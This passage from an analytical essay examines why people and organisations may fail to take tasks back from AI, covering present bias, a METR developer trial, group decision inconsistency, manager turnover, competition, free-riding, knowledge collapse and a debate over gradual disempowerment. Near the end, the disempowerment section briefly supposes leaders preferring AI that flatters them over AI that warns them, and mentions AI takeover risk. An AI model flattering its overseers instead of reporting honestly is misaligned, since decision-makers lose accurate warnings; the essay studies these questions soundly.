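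Present bias may still be a major reason why people act at the last minute, as Heidhues and Strack acknowledge. The proof concerns what an observer can infer, and it means that a list of firms that took tasks back late, or never, would be very weak evidence of procrastination.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

The research organisation METR has unusually direct evidence of people declining to do tasks without AI. In early 2025 it ran a trial that randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. Fortune reports that the 16 developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. METR (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group.

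More of the developers METR approached now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The measured time saving from AI was 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most.

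METR thinks developers are reluctant to work without AI mainly because they now expect more help from it, and most of the evidence fits this. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, the extra 18 hours would have earned the developer $900. An experienced programmer who values an hour at more than $50 would hold such a task back even without present bias. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and it accepts that the cut probably contributed to the reluctance.

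The timing also counts against present bias as the main cause. Developers had to submit a task before they learned whether they could use AI on it. A naif gives little weight to future effort, so they should agree readily in advance and resist when the work begins, but many of these developers resisted in advance. This argument is weaker for tasks they meant to start the same day, when the effort would already have felt immediate.

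Another of METR's observations looks more like procrastination, because some developers didn't do work they had agreed to do. They were less likely to finish a task they had submitted if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. But they may have done the quicker, AI-assisted tasks first and run out of time.

One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to "taking an Uber". That person can still walk, so the comparison suggests reluctance rather than lost skill. It fits Fudenberg and Levine's model, in which unaided work takes more self-control once an easier option is available. METR did not test how well the developers could still program alone, so the trial cannot show whether they had lost skill without noticing. METR's first trial does show that people can be wrong about how much AI helps them, although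 METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

Above all, nobody in the trial had said they wanted to regain the ability to work without AI. They were turning down paid work that came with a restriction. A principal is procrastinating only if they want to take the task back, even if they would rather do it next week.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A firm could adapt the Berkeley design to a real office by asking its accountants on Monday how many of the following Monday's tax reports they will prepare by hand, then asking again on the day. Accountants who think the AI does the job better would choose a low number both times. Present-biased accountants would choose a higher number in advance and cut it when the day came. If accountants had realistic expectations and changed their numbers only because of news about the week's workload, the second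 number should be higher than the first about as often as it is lower.

Cerrone and colleagues describe a gap in this reasoning that Strack and Taubinsky recently found. An experimenter who knows only which option people preferred can explain the same reversals without present bias, given the right assumptions about what people learned between choices. Measuring how strongly people prefer one option, for instance in money, can solve this problem. The firm could ask the accountants how much extra pay they would want for each report done by hand.

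Another approach is to offer people a way to bind themselves. Halfway through the Berkeley experiment, participants could make it likely that their advance choices would count instead of those they made on the day. When this was free, 59% took it. Those who did had previously cut their planned workload by an average of 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 for the rest. Someone who had merely been surprised by a busy week would have had no reason to give up the chance to adjust. But when it cost 25 cents, 91% declined. Cerrone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment. A principal who asks for a retraining contract they cannot cancel is probably present-biased and knows it, but one who doesn't ask may be either unbiased or unaware of their bias.

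Deadlines need similar care, since Heidhues and Strack predict that everyone will rush towards the end. A principal's response to a last chance is more informative. Suppose that a trainer who could restore the team's skill is available only this week. In the weekly example, a naif who has already put the job off for a year would accept, because reclaiming is worth 41.3 to them and they can no longer leave it until next week. A principal who prefers the AI's work would decline. The principal waiting for the regulator would also accept, since 11.5 is better than nothing, so acceptance alone does not prove procrastination. But that principal would be sorry to have lost the chance to wait, which was worth 26.8. A principal who knows that they procrastinate might have asked for the one-week limit themselves.

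A full naif doesn't foresee their own procrastination, so they won't ask for a contract or deadline to prevent it. The best evidence is therefore a record of their stated plans. Each month, the principal could write down a start date and how confident they are of meeting it. Someone who is correctly 80% confident each time would miss six months in a row only about once in 16,000 cases, unless one long disruption caused all the misses. Repeated misses would rule out a settled preference for the AI, and reminders sent on the planned dates would rule out forgetting. An annual test without the AI would show whether the principal knows how skilled the team still is.

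Optimism about free time also produces missed dates. The record can help distinguish it from present bias too, if it includes how busy each month turned out to be. A principal who was wrong only about their workload should start in the months that were as quiet as they had expected, while a present-biased one would often let those months pass as well. Asking a colleague to predict the starting date could also help, since Fedyk's students were much better at predicting their classmates than themselves.

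## When the principal is a firm or a government

Most of the tasks that people hand to AI belong to firms and public bodies, where several people share the decision to take one back. An organisation's decisions can reverse in the same way as a present-biased person's, even though the organisation feels no reluctance. A board may plan to retrain the staff next year, then postpone it to the year after when the time comes. Such an organisation is naive if it plans and budgets as though the next meeting will carry out this one's decision, and sophisticated if it allows for the next meeting to change course. These labels describe the organisation's planning rather than its members' beliefs, so a finance director in a naive organisation may privately expect the retraining to slip while signing a budget that assumes it won't.

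### How consistent people make an inconsistent group

A group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv study people who discount the future at different rates but share the results of a single decision. They prove that the group must be time-inconsistent unless one member makes the decisions or the group sometimes rejects an option that every member prefers. According to a draft of the paper, the inconsistency takes the form of present bias if the group decides by adding up its members' wellbeing.

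Suppose two equal partners in a firm have to take a task back from an AI in either year 1 or year 2. It will cost each of them 10 in year 1 or 13.5 in year 2. The patient partner has a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and the impatient one 0.5, and neither has any present bias. The firm chooses the year in which the sum of the partners' discounted costs is lower.

| When they decide | Option | Patient partner | Impatient partner | Total |
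|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Act in year 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Year 0 | Act in year 2 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 14.3 |
| Year 1 | Act in year 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Year 1 | Act in year 2 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 18.9 |

In year 0 the firm plans to act in year 1, but in year 1 it puts the job off, even though neither partner's preference has changed. The patient partner always prefers year 1, and the impatient partner always prefers year 2. In year 0 the impatient partner cares little about either date, so the firm follows the patient partner's preference. In year 1 the cost is immediate, and the impatient partner would lose more by acting than the patient partner would by waiting. If the cost kept rising by 35% a year, a naive firm would plan every year to act the next year. This ignores any benefit the firm misses by waiting.

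This firm behaves roughly like a person with a β of 0.92. That is a milder bias than most experiments have found in individuals, even though the partners have very different discount rates. If the firm decided weekly, the same rates would produce a β above 0.999. Different discount rates could therefore help explain why a board defers retraining from one annual budget to the next, but not why a team defers it from week to week.

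In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv also had people choose on behalf of others. Three-quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were only adding up everyone's wellbeing, while the rest also cared to some extent about how it was distributed.

A group can avoid the inconsistency by changing how much each member's view counts over time. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency from time invariance. A group's preferences are time-invariant if they don't depend on the date of the meeting. The two properties go together in a person without present bias, but the partners' firm has only time invariance. It would keep to its plan in year 1 if it kept using the totals from year 0, but this would give the impatient partner less say each year. A long contract can have that effect, but a board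 that weighs its members equally at every meeting does not.

### Managers who leave before the benefit arrives

Turnover can produce the same pattern even when one person is in charge at a time. Suppose that taking a public service back from AI causes a government 10 units of political trouble if it acts this term, or 12 if it acts next term. The benefits begin a term after it acts and are worth 30 to the country if it acts now, or 26 if it waits. A minister serves for one term and gives half weight to anything that happens afterwards. Acting now is worth −10 + ½ × 30 = 5 to the minister, and having the successor do it is worth ½ × (26 − 12) = 7. The minister therefore leaves the change to the successor, despite sincerely supporting it, and the successor then faces a similar choice.

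This is the β–δ model with a β of ½ and a term of office as the period. A naive minister passes the job on, trusting the successor to do it, while a sophisticated one expects the successor to pass it on too, compares 5 with nothing, and acts.

If a manager cares nothing for the firm after leaving, the chance of leaving works like extra ordinary discounting. In the weekly example, the benefits of reclaiming the task are worth 99 to a principal without present bias and 69.3 to one with a β of 0.7. They are worth only 60 to a manager who has a 1 in 156 chance of leaving each week, and so expects to stay three years. Yet this manager reclaims the task at once when doing so costs 10. If it costs more than 60, the manager leaves the task with the AI and never plans to take it back, so there is no broken promise for anyone inside the firm to notice.

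Caosun and Aral compare a manager with a three-year horizon and a worker planning a ten-year career. With their illustrative numbers, the manager sets AI use at 0.26 on a scale where 1 means handing everything to AI, while the worker would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86% under the worker's own. For some kinds of work, the manager's choice leaves the worker worse off over a career than having no AI at all.

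*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends this model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become experts only by practising unaided on work that AI can't yet do reliably, and there is less of that work each year. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of experts. It fails to cover 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. A manager who took over in 2026 with a three-year horizon would see the savings and none of the losses. The dates are uncertain because they depend on how fast AI absorbs experts' knowledge, which nobody has measured and which Catrinescu treats as the least certain number in the model.

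Catrinescu also gives a formula for the time needed to turn a junior into an expert once the firm wants one:

rebuild time = (1/κ) · ln[(S̄ − S) / (S̄ − S_min)]

S is the juniors' present skill, S̄ is their potential, S_min is the level that counts as expert, and κ (kappa) is the speed of learning. Suppose κ is 0.3 a year, potential is 1 and the expert level is 0.8. Juniors at 0.5 then need about three years of unaided practice, juniors at 0.2 need 4.6 years, and complete beginners need 5.4. This part of the reclaiming cost therefore levels off, but even the shortest of these periods may be longer than the manager who would have to approve the retraining stays in the job.

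### When rivals keep using AI

Competition can keep a task with the AI even in a firm with no present bias or turnover. A firm that takes work back while its rivals don't will be slower or more expensive, and may lose clients. In the model, this lowers the weekly benefit of reclaiming from b to b − m, where m is the weekly profit lost to rivals. If b is 1 and m is 1.2, the firm loses 0.2 a week by reclaiming the task, so it would refuse even if the switch were free. If every firm in the industry reclaimed the task at the same time, m would be zero and each would gain 99 in benefits for a cost of 10. Competition can also raise the cost of reclaiming if clients turned away during retraining never return.

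A firm in this position would welcome a rule that bound the whole industry but would gain nothing from binding itself alone, whereas a sophisticated procrastinator would pay for a commitment even if it bound nobody else. The two therefore need different remedies, since a retraining contract that would solve the procrastinator's problem could bankrupt the firm.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related trap in which each firm saves money by automating but reduces the consumer spending they all depend on. Firms in the model automate more than is good for their own profits, and better AI makes this worse. The damage comes from lost customers rather than lost skill, but here too it can happen without anyone being short-sighted.

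Competition can also give firms a reason to keep skills. If the same AI fails everywhere at once, the one firm that can work without it may take its rivals' clients, which raises L, the loss that readiness prevents. Firms also compete for staff. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, workers can take their skills to another employer, so a firm cannot keep the whole return from maintaining those skills. Firms then invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, provided workers pay little attention to what a job will teach them. If workers care a great deal about that, firms that cannot offer higher pay may attract them with the chance to build skills. The investment then tends to go to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, not to the weakest, who would most need it if the AI failed.

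### Leaving the skill to others

Free-riding arises when several firms would benefit if any one of them kept a skill. Suppose ten firms could all use one trained team, which is worth 99 to each of them and costs 120. No firm will pay for the team alone, although its total benefit to the ten firms is 990. Each firm counts only its own share of the benefit, so free-riding lowers b without changing the cost.

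If the team costs only 10, any firm would pay for it rather than go without, but each would rather another paid, so the firms may wait for one another. With two firms and a weekly δ of 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which each firm has about an 8% chance of acting each week, and the average delay is five weeks. With ten firms, each has just under a 1% chance, and the average delay rises to ten weeks. Each firm is waiting for another firm to act, not for its own future self, though an outsider could easily mistake the delay for procrastination.

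Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study free-riding across a whole society. To make a good decision, people in their model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Studying a case also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. Individuals ignore this contribution because each one's is tiny. AI then gives them good advice on their own case, which was their main reason for studying. They study less, and shared knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

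X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + N(t))]

X is the precision of shared knowledge, N is the amount added by everyone's studying, and Σ² measures how much the world changes, which makes old knowledge less useful. If Σ² is 0.1 and nobody studies, X falls from 5 to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

The long-run outcome depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for studying reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers the stock of knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If effort responds more strongly than that, knowledge has a tipping point below which it runs down to nothing. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting level. Under some further conditions, people do best with AI of limited accuracy. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

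Taking tasks back would then require more than returning to the old level of AI use. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the work describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild knowledge past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds a similar threshold for a user's ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. It also notes that output can rise while this ability grows more slowly, so good current results are weak evidence of how someone would cope with a change.

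These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. In their main model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which fits poorly with their own example of AI helping scientists design proteins. When they let AI generate new data, some knowledge survives even if people stop studying. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next generation, and argues that including older and younger people together would change the results on stability. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is conditional, because professional norms, curiosity or obligations to an institution can keep people studying. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, and cite minimum years of medical training as an example.

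The best evidence of such free-riding comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. According to Catrinescu, it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. Programmers who ask an AI instead get an answer that nobody else can read. However, the decline began before chatbots, and knowledge may not have fallen along with the number of questions.

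Firms can also free-ride on their AI supplier. One firm's experts add almost nothing to a model that learns from thousands of firms, so the firm can dismiss them without making the model noticeably worse. But Catrinescu points out that no supplier can replace knowledge particular to the firm, such as how its old systems work or why it made a past decision.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

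Kulveit and colleagues extend these concerns from skills to power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has more reason to keep them productive and listen to them than one that depends on oil revenue.

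If AI takes over most work, including policing and administration, companies and states will depend less on people. Those that keep people involved will fall behind those that don't. Companies and states may then drift away from what people want, and the drift can spread from one to the other, for instance when companies use profits from AI to lobby for laws that favour more AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI seeks power.

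Most of these steps would hold even if taking tasks back stayed easy. Firms hand work over because AI does it better or at lower cost, and a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes could neglect them even if they kept their skills. But the claim that the loss would be permanent does depend on tasks being hard to take back, because people who could easily resume the work could do so when the results turned bad. Lost skill is only one obstacle to resuming it. If only one country gave up AI, its rivals might also overtake it, and those who gained from AI would resist the change.

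Skill matters most when firms and individuals stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". By the time they hand over a task, it is already harder to take back. Kulveit and colleagues also see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. That incentive comes from competition and would exist even for countries with no present bias.

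*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, makes the most direct case against the argument. It argues that even if wages vanished, people would still own capital and could tax whatever AI earned, so the likelier danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power, not that everyone loses it. Trustworthy AI could warn the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, and they should be able to agree on limits. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

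The notes also argue that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, with better information and more capable AI to help. A naive principal also expects to deal with the problem later, but the prospect of better information and AI is a real reason to wait, as the pending decision was for the principal awaiting a regulator. Whether waiting is wise depends on how fast the reclaiming cost rises in the meantime, which the notes don't estimate. They also try to construct the strongest version of the opposing view, in which hundreds of officials, owners and executives have to agree, many of them prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and no country can check that another's AI will keep a promise. The notes call this version coherent but still unlikely.

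In a reply to another critic on the forum LessWrong, a member of Kulveit's team agreed with much of the criticism and conceded that the paper had not spelled out how gradual disempowerment relates to the risk of an AI takeover. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, competition would push less work towards AI, and skills that people had kept would be worth more.

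### What organisations can do that individuals cannot

An organisation can have one person schedule an unpleasant job and others do it. A training manager who books the accounts team for a week of work without AI doesn't have to do that work, and so has less reason to put it off. Budgeting ahead can also help. If the two partners had paid a trainer in year 0 for a non-refundable course in year 1, their later disagreement would not have mattered. Auditors from outside a department can test how well its staff work without AI, even if the staff see no need for the test. Giving a single manager full authority avoids the inconsistency that Jackson and Yariv describe, because the decision no longer combines several people's preferences.

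Some employers already have rules of this kind. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that staff must handle unaided before they get access to it, and procedures in which people commit to a judgement before consulting it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before turning to AI. Catrinescu reports that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models such planning in a firm that prepares a reserve of workers while it adopts AI.

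None of this yet shows that organisations keep their skills better than individuals do. The rules at Shell and the hiring at IBM are recent, and an announcement doesn't show whether anyone can still do the work unaided. The Fogbank programme had a budget and a written plan, and it still fell a year behind. A training budget also protects a skill only if the board cannot cancel it at the next meeting. The same members who would have put the job off can usually cut its funding, and in a bad year they can easily save money by cutting a course that prepares staff for a failure that may never happen.
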